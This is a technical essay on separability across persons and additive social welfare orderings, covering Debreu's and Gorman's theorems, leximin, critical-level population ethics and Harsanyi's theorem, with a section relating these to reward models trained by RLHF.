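# Separability across persons and the limits of additive reward models

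## What separability across persons means

A judgement about who should get what is separable across persons when people unaffected by the choice make no difference to which option is better. Suppose a hospital can give two patients equal benefits, or give one a small benefit and the other a large one. Someone who decides by looking at those two patients alone is judging separably. The judgement would not be separable if it also depended on how everyone else on the ward is doing, since neither option affects them.

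Economists and philosophers care about separability because, under modest conditions, it provably implies that the value of an outcome is a sum with one term per person. Engineers who train AI systems on human judgements sometimes use such a sum too, without noting that it is a substantive assumption about distribution among people.

### Lists, orderings and groups

The standard set-up reduces an outcome to a list of numbers, w = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), where w₁ is the welfare of the first person, w₂ that of the second, and so on. In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, Adler uses such lists to rank government policies. His approach works with almost any theory of welfare (pleasant experience, satisfied preferences, a set of objective goods), provided the theory allows comparisons between people, so that an 8 for Ann means the same level of welfare as an 8 for Ben.

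A distributive judgement is a judgement about which of two such lists is better. If someone can compare every pair of lists, and their comparisons never run in a circle, they have an ordering. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, recommends starting from the ordering and treating any score as a way of representing it. A function V represents an ordering if V(w) > V(w′) exactly when w is better than w′. Many functions can represent the same ordering, since doubling every score, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged. Some orderings cannot be represented by any function.

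Now take any group of people, I, and let R be the rest. Write w_I for the welfare levels inside the group and w_R for the levels outside it. The group is separable when, for all possible levels,

(w_I, w_R) is better than (w_I′, w_R) if and only if (w_I, w_R′) is better than (w_I′, w_R′).

Both halves of this line compare the same two ways of treating the group. Within each comparison, the situation of the people in R is the same under both options, but it changes from w_R in the first comparison to w_R′ in the second. An ordering has complete separability when every group is separable. Broome calls this "strong separability", and *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) uses the more descriptive term "independence of non-concerned agents".

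Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* illustrates a failure of separability with goods instead of people. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle when she has ten gallons of gasoline, and presumably prefers the bicycle when she has none. Her ranking of the two is not separable from gasoline, because gasoline helps with the car and not with the bicycle. Separability across people would have to fail for a different reason, because a third person's welfare is not an input to anyone else's in the way gasoline is an input to driving. Much of the dispute over separability is about whether that person's welfare can still bear on how to treat two other people.

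Every one-person group is separable under the weak assumption that raising one person's welfare, while everyone else's stays the same, always makes an outcome better. Separability can then fail only when at least two affected people have conflicting interests and at least one other person is unaffected.

An ordering has an additive representation when there are functions v₁, …, vₙ, one per person, such that the total

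V(w) = v₁(w₁) + v₂(w₂) + … + vₙ(wₙ)

represents it. Each term depends on that one person's situation and on nothing else. Complete separability then follows at once, because unaffected people add the same amount to both totals and their terms cancel. Going the other way, from complete separability to a sum, takes theorems and some further conditions.

A score's formula is a poor guide to whether its ordering has an additive representation. Bergstrom gives the function 1 + x + y + xy, which has a cross term but equals (1 + x)(1 + y). Its logarithm is the sum ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y). Taking the logarithm changes every score but preserves the ordering, so the ordering has an additive representation.

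The definitions so far keep the list of people fixed. To cover choices that change how many people exist, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) defines separability for populations: X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y, where Z is a "background population" that exists either way. Average welfare is separable when the number of people is fixed, because it then ranks outcomes just as the total does, but it is not separable when the number varies. For example, the choice might be between one person at welfare 6 and two people at 5 each. With a bystander at 0, the averages are 3 and about 3.3, so the outcome with two people ranks higher. With a bystander at 10, the averages are 8 and about 6.7, so the outcome with one person ranks higher.

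### A bystander who changes the answer

The same kind of reversal can happen with a fixed population. Suppose three people exist under both of two options. The first two have welfare levels (8, 8) under one option and (4, 15) under the other, while the third has z under both. A rank-weighted sum scores each outcome by multiplying the lowest welfare by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then adding the results. Adler counts rules of this family among the four that predominate in the literature, and he uses whole-number weights of the same pattern in a four-person example.

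With z = 0 the third person is the worst off:

- (8, 8, 0) scores 3×0 + 2×8 + 1×8 = 24
- (4, 15, 0) scores 3×0 + 2×4 + 1×15 = 23

With z = 20 the third person is the best off:

- (8, 8, 20) scores 3×8 + 2×8 + 1×20 = 60
- (4, 15, 20) scores 3×4 + 2×15 + 1×20 = 62

So (8, 8) is better beside a person at 0, and (4, 15) is better beside a person at 20. This is a background reversal, meaning that the better option changes when only the situation of unaffected people changes. The switch happens at z = 13, where both options score 53.

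The reversal occurs because the pair's weights depend on their rank among all three people, which changes with the bystander's position even though nothing else about the pair does. Choosing (8, 8) over (4, 15) gives the worse off of the two affected people 4 more units and the better off 7 fewer. When the bystander is at the bottom and takes the weight of 3, the pair have weights 2 and 1, so the weighted gain of 2×4 = 8 exceeds the loss of 7. When the bystander is at the top, the pair have weights 3 and 2, so the gain is 12 and the loss is 14. A defender of the rule might call this sensible, because the person at 15 is the best off of the three in the first case and in the middle in the second, so a gain to that person deserves more weight in the second. Adler considers it a drawback, because evaluating a transfer between two people under such a rule requires knowing how well off everyone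 else is.

A score that doesn't use ranks can produce the same effect. Broome gives one that multiplies people's welfare levels in pairs and adds the products, which for three people is w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃. He thinks it is well behaved as long as everyone's welfare is positive. If the bystander's welfare is 1, (8, 8) scores 80 and (4, 15) scores 79, so (8, 8) is better. If the bystander's welfare is 20, (8, 8) scores 384 and (4, 15) scores 440, so (4, 15) is better.

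The rule that ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person fails separability in a milder way. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* compares (1, 7, 8) with (1, 3, 5), which tie under this rule because the lowest level in both is 1. Adding 10 to the first person's welfare in both outcomes breaks the tie, since the lowest levels are now 7 and 3. The first person is equally well off in both outcomes but still determines whether the rule strictly prefers one, although no strict preference is reversed.

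The arithmetic above assumes that each person's number already includes any effect that other people have on that person's welfare. The third person in the running example may have such an effect, since life at 4 may be worse beside someone at 20 because it is unfair. In *The value of living longer*, Broome argues that if inequality is bad, it is bad for particular people, so its badness belongs in their welfare. He calls this move "dispersing" a value and insists that it needs justification case by case, because otherwise a theorist could divide up any social value and assign the pieces arbitrarily. Where the move is justified, the 4 beside a person at 20 should have been a lower number from the start. Broome's aim in that essay is also more modest than complete separability. He wants to value each life on its own and then work out the goodness of the whole from those values, which a rank-weighted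 sum allows.

### Additive does not mean utilitarian

Utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is the total of everyone's welfare, is the best-known additive view but not the only one, because the terms in an additive representation may be any functions of each person's welfare. Prioritarians, who give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, also add up one term per person, but their terms rise more and more slowly as welfare increases, as square roots and logarithms do. Here is the running example under the rank-weighted sum and three additive rules. Each cell gives the score of (8, 8) first and of (4, 15) second.

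| Score | z = 0 | z = 20 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-weighted sum | 24, 23 | 60, 62 | changes with z |
| Total welfare | 16, 19 | 36, 39 | (4, 15) both times |
| Sum of square roots | 5.66, 5.87 | 10.13, 10.35 | (4, 15) both times |
| Sum of ln(1 + welfare) | 4.39, 4.38 | 7.44, 7.43 | (8, 8) both times |

The additive scores differ in which option they rank higher, and the one that gives the strongest priority to the worse off ranks the more equal option higher. But each score's ranking stays the same when z changes. No sum over people can reproduce both verdicts in the first row, whatever terms it uses.

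Caring about equality is therefore compatible with separability, as Fleurbaey (2015) argues in *Equality versus Priority*. Partiality is too, since a parent who counts her own child's welfare double still has an additive ordering, with a steeper term for the child. Separability alone doesn't imply the unweighted utilitarian sum. Ng (2000) finds the case for separability compelling, but adds a separate axiom to derive that sum in *From separability to unweighted sum*.

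An ordering can also be separable without being representable by any sum. The leximin ordering compares the worst-off people in two outcomes, then the second worst off if those tie, and so on. Broome points out that leximin is completely separable, yet no numerical score of any form represents it. In the running example, it ranks (8, 8) first for both values of z.

### Reward models

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that gives an option a number. Developers then use the number as a training target or objective. In the usual arrangement for language models, as Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe it, people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and the developers fit a function r that can score any prompt and response, including ones that nobody has compared. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from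 human feedback, the training method in which these scores do their work.)

People are not perfectly consistent, so the fitting needs an account of how rewards relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that someone chooses a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

The log-odds of choosing a over b equal r(a) − r(b), so equal rewards give a probability of one half. If the rewards were the rank-weighted scores above, the difference at z = 0 would be 24 − 23 = 1, and people would choose (8, 8) in about 73 per cent of comparisons. At z = 20 the difference would be −2, and they would choose it in about 12 per cent.

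The formula links choices to differences in r, but it does not specify how r is built or how it depends on the distribution of welfare across people. Some designers use a per-person reward, where they learn a value for each person and add the values up. Others use a whole-outcome reward, where they learn a single number for a complete outcome or response, which need not break down by person. If r is a sum over people, an unaffected person's term cancels in r(b) − r(a), so the background of unaffected people cannot change which option is favoured or the probability of choosing it.

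A probability shift occurs when the background changes how often people choose an option but not which option they choose more often. For example, suppose the reward is the product (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)(1 + w₃), which ranks outcomes exactly as the sum of logarithms does and is therefore completely separable. With the bystander at 0, the rewards are 81 and 80, and people choose (8, 8) about 73 per cent of the time. With the bystander at 1, the rewards are 162 and 160, and people choose it about 88 per cent of the time. Unlike a background reversal, a probability shift alone is not evidence against separability of the ordering, though it does conflict with a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is itself a sum over people.

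### The people judged about and the people who judge

Separability across persons concerns the people a judgement is about, who stand to gain or lose and whose welfare levels make up the list w. Making the judgement is a different role. Dai and Fleisig note that people in that role are called evaluators in the literature on preference modelling and voters in the literature on social choice.

In Bergstrom's example, one person cares about three members of his family, George, Hazel and Isobel. For his concern to take the additive form, the rate at which he would trade bananas for George against bananas for Hazel must not depend on how happy Isobel is. The example involves only his own preferences and doesn't combine them with anyone else's.

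Combining judges is a different problem from combining the people whose welfare is counted, and adding across one group does not imply adding across the other. If a hundred evaluators all judge by the rank-weighted score and a developer averages their rewards, the result is additive across judges. But the average equals the score each evaluator gave, so it still reverses between z = 0 and z = 20. A single evaluator who goes by total welfare is separable across the people whose welfare is counted, even though there are no judges to combine. Several of the conditions that Dai and Fleisig adapt for reward models are about combining judges. One requires that a response every evaluator prefers get the higher reward, and a model could meet it whether or not it is separable across the people whose welfare is counted.

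The roles overlap when people judge outcomes that affect themselves, and the word "utility" makes the overlap harder to notice. Broome complains that economists use the word both for a person's good and for a number that represents a person's preferences, and that they have drawn bad inferences by switching between the two. A reward fitted to an evaluator's choices is a utility of the second kind. In the running example, the 8s are amounts of people's welfare, but the 24 would only describe how the evaluator ranks an outcome.

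## How separability forces a sum

If a judge doesn't let bystanders affect her view of who should get what, then under fairly mild conditions her judgements can be represented as a sum, even if she has never thought of adding anything up. Harsanyi and Broome derive such sums from premises about risk, but separability can yield them without any risk involved.

### Debreu's theorem

Bergstrom credits the first satisfactorily general proof to Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, a discussion paper that appeared in print in 1960. The theorem concerns a fixed set of people and an ordering of every possible list of their welfare levels. It has four conditions:

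- At least three people matter, in the sense that changing one such person's level alone sometimes makes an outcome better or worse.
- Each person's possible levels form a connected range, such as every number from 0 to 100, with no gaps.
- The ordering is continuous. If a series of outcomes, all at least as good as w, gets closer and closer to some limit, then the limit is at least as good as w too, and the same goes for "at least as bad".
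- The ordering has complete separability.

When all four conditions hold, there are continuous functions v₁, …, vₙ whose sum v₁(w₁) + … + vₙ(wₙ) represents the ordering. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) drops a technical condition from Debreu's version and states the result as an equivalence, because any ordering with a continuous additive representation is continuous and completely separable.

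The terms are unique up to a common scale and separate constants, so any other set of terms that represents the same ordering has the form a·vᵢ + bᵢ, where a is positive and the same for everybody. Bergstrom gives a short proof for smooth functions. If two sums represent the same ordering, one is an increasing function F of the other. Differentiating first by one person's level and then by another's gives zero on one side and F″·vᵢ′·vⱼ′ on the other, so F″ is zero and F is a straight line. Comparisons of gains are therefore meaningful. If raising the first person from 4 to 8 adds twice as much as raising the second from 8 to 15 in one additive representation, it does so in all of them.

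Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, state the theorem for persons and stress that the resulting sum need not be utilitarian. To get the utilitarian total, they treat people symmetrically and require the ranking to stay the same under any common rescaling or shift of everyone's welfare numbers. The sum of ln(1 + welfare) fails this requirement. It ranks (8, 8) above (4, 15), but when everyone's welfare rises by 10, it ranks (14, 25) above (18, 18). Blackorby and colleagues find the requirement arbitrary when the welfare numbers are fully meaningful, because it then discards information about how well off people are.

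### Where the addition comes from

Take three people at levels a, b and c. If the group {1, 2} is separable, the first two people's levels affect the ranking only through a single number f(a, b). Bergstrom constructs this number by fixing any background and letting f be the score that the pair gets against it. The overall score is then F(f(a, b), c), with F increasing in f. If {2, 3} is separable as well, the same score equals G(a, g(b, c)), and so

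F(f(a, b), c) = G(a, g(b, c)) for all a, b and c.

If all four functions were addition, the equation would be (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). The core of the proof is that addition is the only continuous, strictly increasing solution, apart from changes of scale.

For a smooth score V, rates of exchange show why separability forces a sum. Let r be the number of units person 2 would have to gain to make up for person 1 losing one small unit, and let s be the same rate between persons 2 and 3. In terms of derivatives, r = V_a/V_b and s = V_b/V_c. Separability of {1, 2} means that r depends only on a and b, and separability of {2, 3} means that s depends only on b and c. The rate between persons 1 and 3 is the product rs, which appears to depend on all three levels.

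It doesn't. Differentiate V_a = r·V_b with respect to b, and V_b = s·V_c with respect to a. Both give the mixed derivative V_ab, and after substitution the two expressions agree only if rs does not change with b. So the exchange between persons 1 and 3 ignores person 2, and {1, 3} is separable although nobody assumed it. And b can drop out of r(a, b)·s(b, c) only if it enters r as a divisor and s as a matching factor:

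r = A(a)/B(b) and s = B(b)/C(c).

Integrating A, B and C gives v₁, v₂ and v₃. The sum v₁ + v₂ + v₃ has the same rates of exchange as V everywhere, so it ranks outcomes the same way.

### Checking a chain of pairs

The argument assumed that two groups were separable and got a third for nothing. Gorman generalised this in 1968. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, states Gorman's theorem and defines two groups as overlapping when they share a member and neither contains the other. If two overlapping groups are each separable, then so are

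- their union,
- their intersection,
- each group without the members it shares with the other,
- the people who belong to exactly one of the two.

Suppose there are four people, and an auditor has established that {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} are separable. Gorman's theorem then supplies the rest:

- {1, 2} and {2, 3} give {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3} and the single people 1, 2 and 3.
- {2, 3} and {3, 4} give {2, 3, 4}, {2, 4} and person 4.
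- {1, 2} and {2, 4} give {1, 2, 4} and {1, 4}.
- {1, 3} and {3, 4} give {1, 3, 4}.

Three checks therefore cover all 14 groups that are neither empty nor everyone. With ten people, checking nine pairs replaces checking 1,022 groups. Each check is still demanding, because the ranking of distributions within the pair has to stay the same whatever levels the people outside it have. If the ordering is anonymous, meaning that swapping who has which level never matters, checking a single pair is enough, because every other pair is a relabelled copy of it.

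Separable pairs must overlap to force a sum. For example, two couples with positive levels might have the score w₁w₂ + w₃w₄. Both {1, 2} and {3, 4} are separable, since a higher product within a couple is always better, but they have no member in common. A gain to person 2 raises the score more when person 1 is better off, and the trade-off between persons 2 and 3 depends on their partners' levels.

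The chain argument also requires the score to respond to each person who links two pairs. The score w₁ + w₃w₄ ignores person 2, and all three pairs in the chain are separable. The ranking within {1, 2} depends only on person 1's level, the ranking within {2, 3} only on person 3's, and the ranking within {3, 4} only on the product of their levels. But {1, 3} is not separable. When person 4 is at 1, giving persons 1 and 3 the levels (4, 1) scores higher than giving them (1, 3), by 5 to 4. When person 4 is at 3, it scores lower, by 7 to 10. An auditor should therefore confirm that the model responds to each linking person before relying on the chain.

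Separability of larger groups gives a coarser sum, in which some terms cover several people. By the chaining theorem that Keeney describes, if {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} are separable, then so is every combination of the blocks {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5}, but nothing follows about groups that include person 1 without person 2. In a society of those five people, Debreu's theorem then gives a sum of three terms, one for each block. The terms for {1, 2} and {4, 5} may include any amount of interaction between the two people in the block.

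### What happens when a condition fails

With only two people, each group to check is a single person, so separability requires little more than that extra welfare be an improvement, but a sum requires more. Suppose (x₁, x₂) is exactly as good as (y₁, y₂), and (y₁, z₂) is exactly as good as (z₁, x₂). Under any sum, adding the two equations and cancelling the repeated terms makes (x₁, z₂) exactly as good as (z₁, y₂). Bergstrom shows that the score w₁ + w₂ + w₁w₂² breaks this rule. It gives 3 to both (1, 1) and (3, 0), and 17 to both (3, 2) and (8, 1). Any sum that kept these ties would also have to tie (1, 2) with (8, 0), but they score 7 and 8.

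The rule is a form of the *double cancellation condition*, which Debreu's theorem needs as an extra premise when there are only two people. Debreu based his proof on a geometric result by Thomsen about three families of parallel straight lines. On a graph of two people's welfare, the three families are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the curves joining equally good outcomes. A sum exists when stretching the two axes can turn those curves into parallel straight lines.

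A third person makes the extra premise unnecessary, but only if that person's welfare also varies continuously. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, gives an example that translates easily into people. Two of them have levels anywhere from 1 to 2, while the third is either ill (w₃ = 1) or well (w₃ = 2), and the score is [⅞(w₁ + w₂)] raised to the power w₃. Every group is separable. If a sum represented this ordering, however, two ties would cause trouble:

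- (2, 1.5, ill) ties with (1, 1, well), at about 3.06.
- (2, 2, ill) ties with (1.14, 1, well), at 3.5.

If the score were a sum, subtracting one tie from the other would show that raising person 2 from 1.5 to 2 is worth exactly as much as raising person 1 from 1 to 1.14. But while the third person is ill, the score follows w₁ + w₂, so raising person 2 is worth far more. This problem can arise in models that describe most people by categories such as "ill" or "employed". Gonzales also finds that even where a sum exists, gaps between the possible welfare levels can leave its terms only loosely determined. If two people's welfare ranges from 0 to 1 and a third's can only be 0, 4 or 9, replacing 4 and 9 with 40 and 900 doesn't change how total welfare ranks outcomes, because the first two people can never make up for a change in the third.

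Separability is not generally enough to guarantee a sum when each person has finitely many levels, as in any actual data set. Wakker notes that the exact conditions for a sum in this case form an infinite sequence of axioms, with no straightforward way to test them.

Leximin shows what continuity contributes, because it is separable but not continuous. Working up from the worst off amounts to finding the lowest welfare level at which two outcomes have different numbers of people, and preferring the outcome with fewer people there. An unaffected person adds one to both counts at the same level, so the comparison doesn't change, and every group is separable. But leximin is not continuous, since it prefers (4, 4, 4) to (x, 100, 100) for every x below 4, however close, yet prefers (4, 100, 100) to (4, 4, 4).

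These jumps prevent any score from representing leximin. For each level t below 100, leximin puts (t, 100, 100) above (t, t, t) but below (s, s, s) for every s greater than t. A score would therefore need a gap between its values for (t, t, t) and (t, 100, 100) at every t, and no two of these gaps could overlap. Each gap would contain a fraction that no other gap contains, which is impossible because there are more levels between 0 and 100 than there are fractions.

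If welfare comes only in whole numbers, though, leximin among three people can be written as a sum, with the term −4^(−w) for each person. One more person at a low level then lowers the sum by more than any change to three people at higher levels could raise it. So judgements collected on a ten-point scale cannot distinguish leximin from a sum with very steep terms. Wakker similarly points out that no observation can refute continuity by itself, although combined with the other conditions it can have empirical consequences that are hard to identify.

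The rule that ranks outcomes by the worst-off person alone is separable in a weaker, non-strict sense, since the background can create or break ties but never reverses a strict preference. The rule is continuous, yet no sum represents it, because under a sum the background could not create or break ties either. Gorman's theorem also requires more than non-strict separability. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs overlapping groups that are non-strictly separable but for which his conclusion fails, and according to *Closure Properties of Independence Concepts for Continuous Utilities*, weak separability does not carry over to unions, intersections or differences. An auditor who checks only for reversals and ignores ties therefore can't use the chain of pairs to conclude that a sum exists.

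Showing that a formula is separable over one range of levels does not show that it is separable over a wider range, even when the formula is simple. The product w₁w₂w₃ is completely separable when all levels are positive, because its logarithm is a sum. If zero and negative levels are allowed, the ranking of the first two people's levels can depend on the third person's. When the third person's level is 1, (8, 8) beats (4, 15) by 64 to 60. At 0 the two options tie, and at −1 the scores are −64 and −60, so (4, 15) wins.

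Finally, the theorem requires an ordering over every combination of levels. Bergstrom notes that this excludes cases in which what one group can have depends on what the others have. Broome (2017), in *The Separability Theorems*, warns that an assumption in the published proofs may be objectionable in some contexts. The natural assumption to question is that every combination is possible. If a person's welfare already includes the harm of being worse off than others, some combinations of her level with theirs may be impossible, which would leave no such outcomes to rank.

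### Populations of different sizes

Debreu's theorem compares outcomes in which the same people exist. For choices that affect how many people there are, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, report the standard result, which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson set out at length in their 2005 book on population ethics. Suppose an ordering is complete and continuous, treats people anonymously, satisfies Pareto (making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement), and has separability for populations. Its score is then

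[g(w₁) − g(c)] + [g(w₂) − g(c)] + … + [g(wₙ) − g(c)],

where g is an increasing function and c now stands for a fixed *critical level*. Adding a person at c makes an outcome neither better nor worse, and adding someone above c improves it.

Among populations of the same size, separability makes the value a sum of one term per person, and anonymity gives everyone the same term g. The derivation also assumes that adding a person at c makes no difference to the value of at least one population. The people already there exist either way, so separability makes them irrelevant, and adding a person at c makes no difference to any other population. We can then compare three people with five by adding two imaginary people at c to the smaller group, which leaves its value unchanged, and comparing the sums. Subtracting 5g(c) from both sums gives the formula.

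With g(w) = w and c = 0, this is total utilitarianism. A concave g gives priority to the worse off. The value of c can decide the choice between one person at 6 and two people at 5 each. Under average welfare, adding a bystander could reverse that choice. If g(w) = w, the two-person option is better by 10 to 6 when c = 0, the options tie at 2 when c = 4, and the one-person option is better by 1 to 0 when c = 5.

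Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Additively-separable and rank-discounted variable-population social welfare functions*, show how much of this result depends on separability. They start from Asheim and Zuber's rival theory, which multiplies the term for the person ranked r from the bottom by βʳ, with β between 0 and 1. Six of Asheim and Zuber's axioms are compatible with both this theory and the critical-level sum, including one that guarantees a critical level. Two of the six allow the removal of an unaffected person who is the best off or the worst off in both options. When Spears and Stefánsson add complete separability for populations of equal size, β can only be 1, which gives the critical-level sum.

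A test can easily miss the gap between those limited axioms and full separability. With β = ½ and g(w) = w, the weights for three people are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. If we compare (8, 8) with (4, 18) for two of them, the critical level cancels because both options have three people.

| Unaffected person's level | Score of (8, 8) | Score of (4, 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 26 |
| 10 | 58 | 54 |
| 20 | 68 | 72 |

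If the bystander is the worst off or best off of the three, the weights of the other two are in the ratio 2 : 1, and (4, 18) ranks higher. The ranking reverses only when the bystander falls between the two unequal people, because the ratio is then 4 : 1. A test that used only very poor and very rich bystanders would find no violation of separability.

If the critical level c is 0, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of excellent lives, which philosophers call the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Spears and Stefánsson note that a fixed positive critical level avoids this, since lives below that level add nothing however many there are. If the ranking is incomplete, so that some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as others, a set of levels can replace the single level c. *The structure of critical sets* (2025) defines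 such a set as the levels at which adding a person produces an outcome that is not comparable with the original.

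## The argument from risk: Harsanyi and Broome

Debreu's theorem assumes separability, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks bystanders might matter. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum over people from premises that don't include separability. They concern choices between risky options, and the main one is that only what is good or bad for individuals counts.

### Harsanyi's theorem

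A *prospect* assigns probabilities to possible outcomes. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, assigns each outcome a utility and ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the theory from four main axioms. Completeness and transitivity make the ranking of prospects an ordering. Independence says that adding the same chance of a third prospect to both A and B doesn't change which is better. Continuity says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B.

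The utility numbers come from gambles. Ann's worst outcome gets 0 and her best gets 1. If an apple is exactly as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the apple has utility 0.6. Different end points would stretch or shift the scale without changing the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Bob's scale has its own end points, so an outcome with utility 0.6 for Bob need not be as good for him as one with utility 0.6 is for Ann.

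Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, that the social ranking satisfies it too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. It follows that there are weights a₁, …, aₙ such that society ranks prospects by the expected value of

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility. Indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. To make every weight positive, we need a stronger Pareto condition, on which a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

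### The proof with two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof by dividing fruit between Ann and Bob. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's utility runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Social utility V is 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. We want to find the social utility of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry.

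1. Consider two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. They are indifferent, so the two flips are equally good.
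2. Society also follows expected utility theory, so the two flips have the same expected V. Since V(coconut, coconut) = 0, doubling both sides gives V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry).
3. When Bob gets a coconut for certain, only Ann's prospects matter. The apple is as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, so V(apple, coconut) = 0.6 × V(banana, coconut). In the same way, V(coconut, strawberry) = 0.5 × V(coconut, banana).
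4. Call the last two social utilities w and v. The answer is 0.6w + 0.5v, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. If the weights are equal, each is ½ and the sum is 0.55.

The addition comes from the first two steps. Two benefits that arrive together half the time are worth as much as the same benefits arriving separately, each half the time. This works with only two people, whereas Debreu's theorem needs a third person or the double cancellation condition.

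The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but stated it only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find it harmless because ethical theory can consider merely possible cases. They note that other proofs avoid the assumption, but the weights are then no longer unique. As with Debreu's theorem, the assumption is harder to accept if unfairness itself harms Ann.

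### How the bystander drops out

Harsanyi's premises rule out background reversals. In the running example, the rank-weighted sum puts (8, 8) above (4, 15) when a third person is at 0, and below it when the third person is at 20. Now let a fair coin decide the third person's level:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | (8, 8, 0) | (4, 15, 20) |
| Prospect B | (4, 15, 0) | (8, 8, 20) |

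By the rank-weighted sum, A has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, and its expected score is 43 against 41.5 for B. But each person has the same chances under both prospects. The first has an even chance of 8 or 4, the second of 8 or 15, and the third of 0 or 20. If each person cares only about their own chances, everyone is indifferent between A and B, and Harsanyi's premise implies that the two are equally good.

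The table adapts a short proof from *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, by Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber. Any rule that produces a background reversal leads to the same contradiction. Someone who wants to keep the reversal can deny that A and B are equally good, arguing that it matters which welfare levels occur together. Or she can deny that society must prefer a prospect that turns out better in every state, a principle that Diamond's coin-flip objection also challenges.

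### From preferences to goodness

Harsanyi adds up utilities that represent what people prefer, and people sometimes prefer what is bad for them. In *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, Broome (1987) therefore restates the theorem in terms of good, a version now known as the interpersonal addition theorem. "Better for Ann" replaces "preferred by Ann", and "better" overall replaces society's preference. The Pareto condition becomes the *principle of personal good*: prospects that are equally good for each person are equally good, and a prospect that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else is better. The conclusion is that one prospect is better than another when it has the higher expected sum of utilities, where each person's utilities represent what is better for that person.

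Suppose we can also compare welfare levels between people, and that it makes no difference who has which level. Then Ann at 4 and Bob at 15 is as good as Ann at 15 and Bob at 4. Every such swap must leave the sum unchanged, so Ann's and Bob's utility functions can differ only by a constant, which cancels when we compare outcomes. We can therefore use one function u for everybody, and the sum becomes u(w₁) + … + u(wₙ).

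It follows, as Broome emphasises in *General and Personal Good*, that the value of avoiding risk and the value of avoiding inequality go together. For one person, 8 for certain is better than an even chance of 4 or 15 exactly when 2u(8) is greater than u(4) + u(15), and the same condition determines whether (8, 8) is better than (4, 15) for two people. The certain 8 and the equal distribution are better if u is ln(1 + w), but the gamble and the unequal distribution are better if u is the square root of w, or w itself. So someone who accepts the premises and ranks (8, 8) first has to think that 8 for certain is better for a single person than the gamble.

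Broome gets from a sum of utilities to a sum of good by using *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, the claim that one prospect is better for someone than another exactly when it gives that person more expected welfare. Utility is then a linear function of welfare, and the theorem yields the utilitarian total. Broome grants that the hypothesis looks implausible at first sight. It implies that an even-odds gamble that either doubles a person's welfare or reduces it to zero is as good for that person as not gambling.

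### What the utilities measure

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had not shown that the utilities measure welfare. If utility is the square root of welfare, the utilities sum to 4.47 for welfare levels (5, 5) and to 3.16 for (10, 0), although total welfare is 10 in both. The theorem is compatible with this prioritarian ranking of (5, 5) above (10, 0). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen about what the theorem proves by itself.

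Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen called the more informative of Harsanyi's two main results "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse this criticism without examining it further, while those who worked with utilitarian formulas made little effort to answer it. The criticism became better known through *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark 2012), a chapter that dates from 1991 and describes Harsanyi's results as axiomatizations of "weighted utilitarian" rules.

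*Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* traces the objection to the claim that expected utility theory gives only an ordering, while utilitarianism needs meaningful differences in welfare. For example, suppose we compute Ann's expected utility for every prospect on a scale from 0 to 1, then square the results. The squares rank all prospects as before, but the square for a gamble is no longer the average of the squares for its outcomes. We cannot tell from her ranking alone whether the original numbers or the squares measure her welfare.

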